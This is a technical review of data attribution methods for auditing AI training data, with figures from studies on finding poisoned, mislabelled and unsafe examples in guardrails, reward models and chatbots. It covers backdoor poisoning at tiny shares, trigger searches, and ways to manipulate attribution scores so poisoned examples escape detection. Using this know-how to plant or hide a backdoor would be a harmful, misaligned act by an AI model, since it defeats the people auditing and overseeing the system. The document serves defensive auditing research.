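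The guardrail trained on the remaining videos had an average accuracy of 76.7% on 535 AI-generated test videos, compared with 73.9% without filtering. Training on a random subset of the same size and mix of categories gave 73.0%, so the improvement came from which videos the filter kept, not from the smaller training set.

This doesn't mean that most of the removed videos were mislabelled. Two graduate students labelled 100 of the kept videos and agreed closely with the existing labels (Cohen's kappa of about 0.86), but Nahin and colleagues report no such check of the removed ones. A 60% error rate would be surprising, since the CourtGuard researchers changed only about 14% of the labels they checked in two text datasets. Nahin and colleagues accept that the filter may discard some correct examples. The finished guardrail classified only 66% of violent test videos correctly, well below its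 average. They give no category figures for the unfiltered version, so it is unclear whether losing so many violent training videos caused this.

Like any search that relies on ordinary trusted examples, this filter is poorly suited to finding a backdoor. If it removed poisoned videos at the same 60% rate as the rest, about 13 of 32 would remain.

### Unsafe examples among ordinary conversations

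With text-writing models, the task is usually to find training examples that taught a chatbot to give harmful answers. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) made two datasets by adding such examples to 41,573 ordinary conversations. One contained 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, and the other contained 65 from XSTest-Response, a set of labelled answers to safety test questions. Both also included more than 100 examples of a chatbot responding safely to a harmful request. The paper reports an unsafe share below 0.025%, but its counts give 0.23% and 0.16%.

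The researchers first tried to trace the chatbot's harmful answers directly to training examples. This worked badly because a long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words, whose gradients outweighed those of the few harmful ones. They then started from the training data instead. Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's guardrail classifier, flagged fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, which people then checked. The researchers ranked the whole dataset by how similar its gradients were to those of the confirmed unsafe examples.

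For the ToxicChat examples, the AUPRC was 0.52 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.49 with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Guessing would score about 0.002. The 100 examples ranked highest with Llama included 51 of the 97 unsafe ones. For XSTest-Response, the AUPRC was 0.74 with Llama and 0.64 with Gemma. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the paper's definition of recall counts every unsafe example, apparently including the ones that people had already confirmed.

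WildGuard, an existing guardrail that reads each example and judges it, did comparably well without attribution, with an AUPRC of 0.445 on ToxicChat and 0.859 on XSTest-Response. Pan and colleagues say it did well on XSTest-Response because the harm in those examples is explicit and resembles WildGuard's own training data. Attribution has a clearer advantage when nothing in an example looks unsafe. In another test, the researchers added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with the person's occupation, and traced 50 biased predictions back to the training data. Attribution had an AUPRC of 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.09 for a method based on text embeddings.

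Retraining gave less consistent results. After the researchers removed the top 100 examples for XSTest-Response, the share of harmful test prompts that the Llama model answered fell from 50% to 5%. When Llama Guard 3 chose the 100 examples instead, the share stayed at 50%, even though its list contained just as many unsafe examples. The few unsafe examples that each method missed may have differed in importance, or the gap may be due to chance in training, since the test had only 20 prompts. In the ToxicChat version, which had 30 test prompts, the Gemma model retrained on filtered data answered 67%, compared with 83% for a model that had never seen the unsafe examples. The difference may come from added examples of safe responses, which remained in the filtered data but were absent from the comparison model's training data.

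### Tracing bad answers through hidden states

Li and colleagues report much higher scores for RepT, which compares hidden states and their gradients instead of parameter gradients. They fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,750 clean examples and 250 harmful ones (5%). They then gave each model new harmful prompts and traced its answers back to the training data. RepT's AUPRC was between 0.997 and 1.000. On average, at least 241 of the 250 examples it ranked highest were harmful.

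The methods based on parameter gradients did far worse. LESS, which measures the angle between gradients and ignores their size, scored 0.59 to 0.73. Classical influence functions scored 0.09 to 0.22 and DataInf 0.02 to 0.14, when guessing would score about 0.05. In a second test, the researchers planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned examples among 5,000. RepT scored 1.000 on all three models, and no gradient method exceeded 0.12. In a third test, with 100 factual errors among 1,000 examples, RepT scored 0.93 to 0.998 and the gradient methods improved, in some cases exceeding 0.7.

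Li and colleagues identified answer length as one problem. Each example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and short answers tend to have larger gradients than long ones. A method that multiplies gradients together can therefore rank a short, irrelevant answer above a long, relevant one. Adjusting for gradient size helped TracIn considerably on harmful examples, raising its AUPRC from 0.17 to 0.59 on one model, but it hardly helped on the backdoor.

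RepT was also faster than DataInf, taking 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model instead of over ten hours. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS. RepT can also mark the words in a training example that best match the bad answer. In one test, it highlighted the wrong chemical symbol from which a model had learned a false fact about silver, which would save a reviewer from searching the whole example.

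These tests favoured the auditor. The harmful training examples and the test prompts came from the same collection, so they resembled each other. A good guardrail classifier could probably have found the harmful examples in such clean data without tracing, but Li and colleagues compared RepT only with other attribution methods. In the backdoor test, every prompt they traced contained the trigger, so the auditor had already solved the hardest part of the problem. The results show that RepT can find the source of a known backdoor when there are many similar poisoned examples.

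### Why results for gradient methods differ

Min and colleagues got an AUC of 0.80 with a compressed version of DataInf. But in Li and colleagues' tests on harmful and poisoned examples, DataInf was often no better than guessing.

The choice of score explains part of this. The AUC of 0.80 corresponds to an AUPRC of 0.237 with 6.56% of the labels flipped. In the RepT paper, plain TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.12 to 0.26 on harmful examples, with 5% of the data corrupted. Comparing the AUC from one paper with the AUPRC from the other would suggest a large gap, even though the results overlap.

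The behaviour measure probably matters more. A reward model gives each response a single number, so the preference loss measures only the judgment that the auditor wants to trace. The loss on a written answer covers every word, including the many unrelated to the fault. Pan and colleagues had this problem with long harmful answers but not with short predictions of someone's occupation.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues found that the choice of measure significantly affected how well attribution worked, both in experiments on language models and in a search for wrong image labels. A measure matched to the fault could reveal training examples that the default loss had obscured. Experiments that use only the response loss may therefore make gradient methods look worse than they are.

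Methods can also rank examples differently because they estimate different things. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one more training step, while influence functions and DataInf estimate where the parameters would settle after further training. Li and colleagues computed both for a simple image classifier, and the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. Taking five training steps instead of one barely changed the ranking.

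The shortcuts also introduce approximation error. Li and colleagues compared each shortcut with the full calculation for the same question. The rankings agreed well for small changes and less well for larger ones, such as deleting a whole group of examples.

These findings are fairly encouraging for a guardrail classifier that answers with a single word, because there is no surrounding text to dilute the measure. But none of these experiments traced a text guardrail's decisions, so they did not test whether attribution works for one.

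### A filter that needs no observed fault

All the methods so far need a starting point, such as a bad answer, a trusted set or some confirmed unsafe examples. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to do without one. Before fine-tuning begins, their filter checks the gradient of each training example separately for an unusual shape.

The filter uses the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns hidden states into scores for each possible next token. This gradient is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each formed by multiplying one column by one row. The singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how strong each pattern is. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, converts them to shares $p_j$ that add up to 1, and calculates how evenly they are spread:

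$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l} \qquad\qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

$\bar H$ is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because they have to teach the model both its normal task and the response to the trigger. The filter plots all the scores and puts its cut-off in the dip between the low group and the high group. If there is no clear dip, it uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7.

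The filter was tested against four kinds of backdoor on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Without a defence, the backdoors worked on 50% to 99.5% of test questions. In all 16 combinations, the filter caught every poisoned example, and the backdoors never worked after filtering. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so a dataset of 33,000 examples would take less than half an hour.

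On one dataset, WebQA, only 53% to 58% of the flagged examples were poisoned, so the filter also flagged about 8% to 10% of the clean ones. GraCeFul, an older method that sorts gradients into clusters, flagged almost no clean examples there. It missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones, but the backdoors still failed after retraining. At least in that experiment, an auditor didn't have to find every poisoned example to disable the backdoors.

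GradSentry in this form wouldn't work on many oversight models. When a model outputs a single token, the output layer's gradient is a column vector times a row vector, so it has only one nonzero singular value and $\bar H$ is 0 for every example, clean or poisoned. The same is true of a reward model, whose last layer produces one number. An auditor would have to use the gradient of another layer, and the poisoned examples might not stand out there.

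The filter's good results may also be partly due to answer length. Each additional token can add another pattern to the gradient, so longer answers can have higher scores. The backdoors in these tests all made the model add unwanted text to short answers. If the filter was partly detecting that extra length, it would do worse against poisoned examples whose answers are as short as the clean ones.

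### How small a share the tests covered

The table compares the tests by the share of corrupted examples. The results are AUPRC unless it says otherwise.

| Fault | Model type | Share corrupted | What the auditor knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for length | Reward model | 6.56% of 15,000 | 2,629 trusted pairs chosen to expose the bias | 0.24 (AUC 0.80) |
| Preference for flattery | Reward model | 4.17% of 15,000 | 171 trusted pairs chosen to expose the bias | 0.12 (AUC 0.71) |
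| Wrong video labels | Video guardrail | Unknown | 644 trusted videos | Accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.7% |
| Unsafe answers, ToxicChat | Text generator | 0.23% of 41,797 | Some of the unsafe examples | 0.49–0.52 |
| Unsafe answers, XSTest-Response | Text generator | 0.16% of 41,759 | Some of the unsafe examples | 0.64–0.74 |
| Gender bias | Text generator | 1.5% of 10,150 | 50 biased predictions | 0.47–0.53 |
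| Harmful answers | Text generator | 5% of 5,000 | A harmful answer | RepT 0.997–1.000, gradient methods 0.02–0.73 |
| Backdoor | Text generator | 5% of 5,000 | An answer to a prompt with the trigger | RepT 1.000, gradient methods 0.04–0.11 |
| Factual errors | Text generator | 10% of 1,000 | A wrong answer | RepT 0.93–0.998 |
| Backdoor | Text generator | 10% | Nothing about the fault | GradSentry caught all, with many false positives on WebQA |

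Bowers and colleagues studied a backdoor in a guardrail classifier that needed about 32 poisoned examples among 33,000, or 0.1%. The corrupted share was 43 to 68 times as high in the reward model tests and about 50 to 100 times as high in the backdoor tests. Zhao and colleagues say that GradSentry works with as little as 1% poisoned data, which is still ten times the share in the guardrail experiment.

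Only the tests by Pan and colleagues used a share of corrupted examples close to the guardrail's. They had 65 unsafe examples among 41,759, about 1.6 times the guardrail's share, and attribution ranked most of them near the top. A tiny share therefore doesn't by itself make attribution fail. But those examples contained visibly harmful answers, a guardrail could detect them from their text alone, and the auditor already had some of them at the start. A poisoned example for a guardrail classifier may be an ordinary-looking text with a one-word label, and nobody may have noticed a wrong decision yet.

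The reward model results give a rough idea of the work involved if the share were that small. Suppose an auditor searched 33,000 examples for 32 poisoned ones, with the same error rates as in the search for length bias. The auditor would catch about 26 of them but also flag some 11,000 clean examples, more than 400 for each poisoned one caught. At its false positive rate on WebQA, GradSentry would flag about 3,000 clean examples. That is about as many as the 2,950 an auditor would have to sample at random for a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned example, but the flagged group would contain all 32 if the filter still caught everything. With so few poisoned examples, however, there might be no visible dip between the two groups of scores, and the filter would have to fall back on its fixed cut-off.

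## What limits attribution on large datasets and against deliberate tampering

Computing time used to be the main obstacle to tracing a classifier's decisions back to examples in a large training set, but it is now a small one. Attribution scores are still only approximate, and most of the examples they flag as suspect are clean. Auditors may also have no wrong decision to trace if the classifier has a backdoor, and someone who controls the training run can manipulate the scores.

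### Computing time

Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset for training chatbots, in 61 minutes on eight H100 chips. At that rate, 33,000 examples would take about two minutes. They used SimpleLoRIF, the simplified version of LoRIF described earlier, which omits the curvature adjustment and computes gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass through the network and then a backward pass from the output, which normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Because the last four blocks are closest to the output, the backward pass can stop early. The researchers chose the number of blocks using a mathematics test, in which four gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight improved little on four.

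The speed also comes from using a small model. Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used the filtered data to train other models with up to 8 billion parameters. Min and colleagues used gradients from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and needed 11 hours for 100,000 pairs.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether such simplified gradients are still informative by using a known side effect of fine-tuning. A model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, although none of its training examples contains such an answer. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to code from two models trained this way, then ranked training examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the answers. The examples were 6,000 insecure pieces of code and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The ranking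 separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Before the insecure-code training, the same test gave AUCs of 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. Mistral's result therefore reflects what the model learned in that training, but half of Qwen's small lead over guessing was already there. Tracing Mistral's harmful answers with Qwen's gradients lowered the AUC to 0.247, so secure code ranked above insecure code about three times in four. Tracing Qwen's harmful answers with Mistral's gradients worked almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.832. An auditor who saves money by computing gradients with a different model could get either a good ranking or a reversed one.

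As a practical test, Reddy and colleagues created a filtered dataset called SafeTulu by removing the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another public dataset. They trained several models on the remaining data and attacked them with an automated jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

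| Model trained | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo, 1 billion | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The "up to 22%" that Reddy and colleagues report is a relative reduction, corresponding to Qwen's fall from 47.7% to 37%. The models' general abilities mostly stayed about the same. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% raised the smaller Llama model's figure to 39%, slightly above the figure for unfiltered data.

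SafeTulu shows that attribution can find data that weakens a chatbot's safety, but it doesn't test whether attribution can find sabotage, because nobody had planted corrupted examples in Tulu 3. The filter also removed about 188,000 examples, too many for anyone to read.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reduces computation in another way. It computes gradient similarities for a sample of the data and trains a small text encoder to reproduce the resulting ranking. The encoder can then score the remaining examples without computing more gradients. It was 18 to 35 times as fast as LoGra, a method that compresses gradients, and needed only 300 training examples to rank data more accurately than gradient methods run on smaller models. Its performance drops significantly on kinds of data not seen in training, which is a drawback for an auditor because a poisoned example may be unlike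 anything in the sample.

### How accurate the scores are

In an early test on language models, gradient-based attribution worked poorly when harmful examples were rare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on small mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then traced the models' harmful answers. When half of the examples were harmful, the top-ranked example for the Llama 2 model was harmful at least 92.5% of the time with each of three gradient methods. When 8% were harmful, this happened only 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The rates for the Mistral model were slightly higher, at 10% to 21%.

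Simply comparing hidden states ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time, even at the 8% share. But there were 20 harmful examples, and the top 20 places in the ranking contained only 51% of them with Llama and 16% with Mistral. An auditor checking those 20 places would have found one harmful example quickly but missed many of the others.

Li and colleagues gave three explanations. One concerns the damping term $\lambda I$, which makes the Hessian invertible. If the loss curves in only a few of the many directions in which the parameters can move, then

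$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

and the curvature adjustment does little more than multiply every score by the same number. This would explain why methods with and without the adjustment gave similar results. Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum, which the influence formula assumes.

They also argued that changes in a model's parameters don't reliably indicate changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 91 percentage points with the harmful data and 0.2 with the harmless data. This argument is weaker, because distance ignores direction. The influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour measure, so two changes of equal length can have very different estimated effects.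 Later experiments with other behaviour measures, described above, gave better results.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more careful test. They chose something a model could learn, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that showed it. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other got wrong, which is good evidence that the full model had learned the answers from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of those sentences were among the ten training examples with the highest influence. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

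The results depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed sentences. For word order in certain questions, and for words like "anymore" that need a negative, the best figure was 51%. It was 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and for facts it was 35% with one collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly and did as well as attribution on the questions, but worse in the other tests.

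Most of the other highly ranked sentences about grammar were relevant in a less direct way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. An auditor tracing a missed request about counterfeit medicines can expect a similar mixture. Many of the top examples may have affected the decision even though they are ordinary, correctly labelled texts about medicines. A high score is a reason to read an example, but it isn't evidence that someone tampered with it.

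Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical rules, they could not find the removed sentences using influence on the correct sentence alone. An auditor who knows a backdoor's trigger could perhaps make a similar comparison, using the same request with and without the trigger.

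Gradient similarity without a curvature adjustment was consistently the weakest of the three methods tested, and SimpleLoRIF also omits that adjustment. An approximation related to EK-FAC was the most consistent. However, the models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for errors in methods that follow the training run step by step, as TracIn does. These methods assume plain gradient descent, which changes a parameter $\theta$ by the step size $\eta$ times the gradient $g$. Developers nearly always use a different algorithm, AdamW. Apart from a term that slowly shrinks the parameters, the two updates are

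$$\text{plain: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AdamW: } \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one parameter's gradient is always 1 and another's is always 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first 1,000 times as far, but AdamW moves both about equally. A method that assumes plain descent therefore gives too little weight to parameters with small gradients. These may include parameters that respond only to a rare trigger, because most examples barely affect them.

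To measure the error, Deng and colleagues left one example out of a single training step, repeated the rest of the run, and recorded how the final model changed. They compared these changes with the estimates using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the smallest of three step sizes, the correlation was 0.33 when the formula assumed plain gradient descent and 0.67 when it accounted for AdamW. With the largest step size, these fell to 0.16 and 0.28. For GPT-2, the AdamW version reached 0.73 to 0.84.

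The remaining error grows with the step size and the number of steps left in training, so the estimates are least reliable for examples the model saw early. An audit can still be useful when the correlation over the whole dataset is low, because the auditor mainly needs the worst examples to rank near the top. But the auditor needs to know which training algorithm and step sizes the developer used.

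Rankings may also change when the data change slightly. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) calculated the share of training-example pairs guaranteed to keep their order in a TRAK ranking if the data shifted by a limited amount. For an image classifier, the share was 0% with a standard measure of the shift and 68.7% with a measure adapted to the model's own features. A pair without a guarantee might still keep its order, so the 0% result mostly shows how weak the standard calculation was.

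### A few bad examples among many good ones

Even an accurate detector produces a poor list of suspects when bad examples are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and 32 of 33,000 examples are bad. It will flag about 26 bad examples and 1,650 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are bad, is about 1.5%. If $\pi$ is the share of bad examples in the dataset, $t$ the share of them that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean examples that it flags, then

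$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies the formula to the same detector and larger numbers of bad examples. The higher shares are typical of published tests.

| Bad examples among 33,000 | Bad examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,650 (5%) | 1,320 | 1,570 | 46% |
| 330 (1%) | 264 | 1,630 | 14% |
| 32 (0.1%) | 26 | 1,650 | 1.5% |

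The detector is still useful in the hardest case. Reading its list would take a reviewer 28 hours at a minute per example. The same number of examples chosen at random would contain, on average, fewer than two of the 32 bad ones, while the detector's list would contain about 16 times as many. The flagged bad examples may also resemble one another, so finding one could make the others easier to recognise.

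The work of reading flagged examples grows with the dataset even if the number of bad examples doesn't. With 32 bad examples in a dataset the size of Tulu 3, the same detector would flag about 47,000 clean ones. Reading them all would take nearly 20 working weeks, after an hour of computing. In the smaller dataset, at least half of the flagged examples would be bad only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.08% of the clean ones.

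A false positive rate of 5% is plausible. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that a filter for captioned images removed 5% of a dataset that contained no poisoned examples. Other filters do better, such as the one in *SAGE* (2026), which starts from verified examples. It found more than 480 of 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and wrongly removed about 270 to 500 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.5% to 1%. At that rate, an auditor of 33,000 examples would have to read roughly 180 to 340 clean ones, which would take a few hours. But 1% of the images in *SAGE* were poisoned, ten times the share in the guardrail example, and the filter might catch a smaller proportion if there were fewer to find.

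Language models that read the data directly have the same difficulty. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), researchers had Claude Haiku check a 1% sample of transcripts from a poisoned training run for signs of tampering. With the best of several prompts, it flagged 22 transcripts, of which only one was a true positive. Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 transcripts in a sample of 409 and caught none of the poisoned behaviour, which involved unauthorised use of a tool rather than harmful language.

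Combining two detectors improves precision less when they mistakenly flag the same clean examples. If their mistakes were independent, and each caught 80% of the bad examples and flagged 5% of the clean ones, they would agree on about 20 bad examples and 82 clean ones, raising precision from 1.5% to 20%. In practice, a clean example that looks odd by one measure can look odd by others too. TraceGuard ranks examples by six features. In one clean dataset, it removed 43% of the examples that ranked near the top on at least three of them.

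The wrongly flagged examples are also not a random selection. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which attribution must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary conversations included safe look-alikes, such as refusals of harmful requests, and attribution did substantially worse. In some of the benchmark's applications, simpler methods such as a language-model classifier matched or beat attribution. Kachler and colleagues used part of the same benchmark, with 66 toxic examples among 10,000 and a 1-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.007.

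| Method | AUPRC | AUPRC with safe look-alikes | Time with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.758 | 0.659 | 80 minutes |
| Influcoder | 0.714 | 0.646 | 2 minutes, plus 4 to set up |
| Gradient similarity | 0.689 | 0.631 | 23 minutes |
| Text encoder without special training | 0.554 | 0.544 | 2 minutes |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.422 | 0.404 | 4 minutes |
| Keyword search | 0.295 | 0.292 | Not reported |
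| DataInf | 0.176 | 0.152 | 84 minutes |

These are good results for such a small share of toxic examples, although the toxicity was visible in the text. Hidden-state similarity did worse than most gradient methods here, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found in 2024. No method has been best in every test, so an auditor should try several.

The look-alikes are often the examples a developer most needs to keep. SafeTulu's filter removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall, but 41% of the records from WildGuardMix and 39% from WildJailbreak, two collections used to train safe behaviour. Some of the removed records were plain refusals of illegal requests. In a guardrail's training data, the most likely look-alikes are correctly labelled borderline requests, which the classifier uses to learn the boundary between what the policy allows and what it prohibits.

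### Finding a wrong decision to trace

Most attribution methods start from a wrong decision, but a backdoor causes no wrong decisions until its trigger appears in an input, and the attacker has no reason to use the trigger before it is needed. RepT's perfect score in the earlier backdoor test depended on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor without such a prompt might get one from an incident report, errors on a trusted set, or an automated search.

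Incident reports are the most direct source because each one describes a real failure. Reddy and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, one by Hammoudeh and Lowd and one by Shan and colleagues, in which researchers traced an observed attack back to its training examples. But users mostly report faults that annoy them, so incident reports are better at revealing false alarms than missed attacks. A student whose chemistry question the guardrail blocked may complain, while someone who got a forbidden answer is unlikely to. Developers can learn about some missed attacks from the outside researchers they pay and from their own monitoring. They also need to keep the full text of suspicious requests, because a shortened or paraphrased record might leave out the trigger.

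Errors on a trusted set reveal faults that affect ordinary inputs, such as the preferences for long or flattering answers that Min and colleagues traced. A backdoor may cause no errors to trace if the trusted set lacks its trigger, and adding more requests without the trigger would not help.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated search could find unknown triggers. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made a model label harmful messages as safe, which is close to what a corrupted guardrail would do. The search was given the model's weights and the kind of misbehaviour to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison.

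Three methods that use gradients to construct a suspicious input never recovered a trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, which also make a model misbehave but don't help identify the poisoned examples. A simpler method found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved.

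However, Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. Most of the models had also been trained on data that was 10% poisoned, so their backdoors may have been easier to set off than one created by poisoning 0.1% of the data. Testing 24,000 candidate triggers on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, which a classifier handling 1,000 requests a second could finish in an hour. If a trigger consists of two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10 billion possible pairs, and the same search would take more than 47 years. A trigger that depends on the meaning or style of a request might not be on any list of tokens.

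Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they noticed that some of the corrupted models had become unusually easy to jailbreak in general. That could give an auditor a reason to examine the training data more closely, but not a trigger or an example to start from.

Another option is to score examples without any observed fault. Self-influence measures how strongly an example affects the model's output on that same example. With $\varphi_i$ for the example's features, such as a compressed gradient, and $Q$ for the matrix that describes how those features vary across the dataset, Li, Li and Chen define it as

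$$\text{SI}_i = \varphi_i^{\top} Q^{-1} \varphi_i$$

An example scores high if few others resemble it. In an image dataset with wrong labels, the 20% of examples with the highest scores included 94.1% of the wrong labels, and the AUC was 0.970. In a dataset of 33,000 examples, the top 20% would be 6,600, which would take 110 hours to read at one minute each.

Self-influence is less suited to finding a group of similar poisoned examples, because they can lower one another's scores. In the earlier example, where a single parameter controls the response to the trigger, one poisoned example would have a self-influence of 1/2, but each of 32 copies would have only 1/33. The repetition that makes a backdoor reliable can therefore also make the poisoned examples look less unusual.

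### When someone manipulates the scores

The errors in attribution scores discussed so far are accidental. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on attribution has rarely considered people who try to manipulate the scores while keeping the model useful. Some people who could poison a safety classifier's data would have a reason to manipulate the scores in this way.

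Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that someone can manipulate the influence scores of simple models. They used logistic regressions that classified images using features from a fixed network. For each of three datasets, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to make each one the most influential in the dataset by changing only the model. They succeeded with 64% to 88% of the images while keeping the model's accuracy within 3% of the original. Allowing accuracy to fall by about 4% to 6% raised the success rate to between 85% and 94%. They also proved that for some examples, no model can make this manipulation work.

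In this experiment, the manipulator controlled the training run. An insider might have that access, but a contractor who only supplies labels would not. The manipulator also aimed to make examples look more important, as someone might if influence determined payment. A saboteur would instead want poisoned examples to look less important.

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, showed that scores can also be pushed down. They studied proposals to pay authors according to how much their books influence a model's output. Using a small language model, they reduced the share credited to authors by 62.5% under TRAK and by 16.7% under LoGra, although the model could still imitate the authors' styles. They did this without altering the authors' texts or knowing which attribution method would determine the payments. However, the model's accuracy at predicting new text by the authors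 fell from 68% to 48%. A milder version reduced the credit under TRAK by 36% and left the accuracy at 58%. A developer would probably notice either drop in accuracy in a guardrail, but someone hiding only a few dozen examples might not need such a large change.

*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) showed that a related kind of score could be manipulated on image classifiers with access only to the models' outputs. None of these three experiments involved a guardrail classifier or a reward model. An independent auditor could reduce the risk from a dishonest trainer by training a separate model on the approved data and computing the scores from that model.

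Training a separate model wouldn't help if the data themselves cause the method to give wrong results. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found that influence functions are especially likely to underestimate the effect of removing examples when the model has at least as many parameters as there are training examples. They describe a simple class of poisoning attacks that would escape a detector based on these estimates. Their rescaled version would detect the same attacks with little extra computation.

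## Deciding what to remove and proving that it helped

An attribution ranking gives an auditor an order for reading the training data, but most of the examples near the top will usually be clean. The auditor still has to read these examples, decide what to do with the bad ones, and retrain the classifier to find out whether the fault is gone.

### Reviewing the suspects

Before anyone edits the data, the auditor should copy the training set, the finished model and its checkpoints, the training code and settings, the access logs and the request that revealed the fault. The auditor should store these copies and their hashes where the dataset's maintainers can't change them. If someone deletes a suspicious record first, the evidence of who added it may disappear too, and a later retraining test won't have the original data for comparison. The auditor should also save the ranked list of examples,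 so that nobody can drop one before reviewers see it.

Reviewers then read the top of the list without seeing the scores or the existing labels. A reviewer who knows that an example ranked third out of 33,000 will probably look harder for a problem. Mixing in an equal number of random examples gives the auditor a baseline rate of ordinary mistakes, as in Min and colleagues' check of 100 high-ranking and 100 random pairs. Each reviewer labels the text under the written policy and also notes anything that seems out of place, because a poisoned example can have a correct label.

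The auditor next looks up the confirmed bad examples in the inventory and version history. If one supplier provided 5% of the dataset but 20 of the 24 bad examples, the auditor has good reason to read everything from that supplier. The pattern doesn't prove sabotage, because honest mistakes also cluster and an intruder could have used an employee's account. The auditor can also start a wider search from the confirmed examples, using a method like the one in *SAGE*, which doesn't require estimating how many other examples are bad or knowing what kind of attack produced them.

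### Deleting, relabelling or rebuilding

Deletion is the simplest remedy, and usually the right one when the text itself is suspect or reviewers can't agree on its label. Removing an example does little harm if the dataset has many similar ones, but a rare example may have no substitute.

Relabelling keeps the text in the training data, so it suits a genuine request with a wrong label. It can also counteract bad examples that the auditor missed. If 24 of 32 poisoned examples get correct labels, the classifier trains on 24 examples of blocking a request with the trigger and only eight of allowing one.

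Rebuilding means going back to the last version of the dataset that the auditor trusts, then adding the later data back after review. This removes even bad examples that nobody has found. Until the review is finished, though, the classifier lacks everything it learned from the newer data, including recent jailbreaks.

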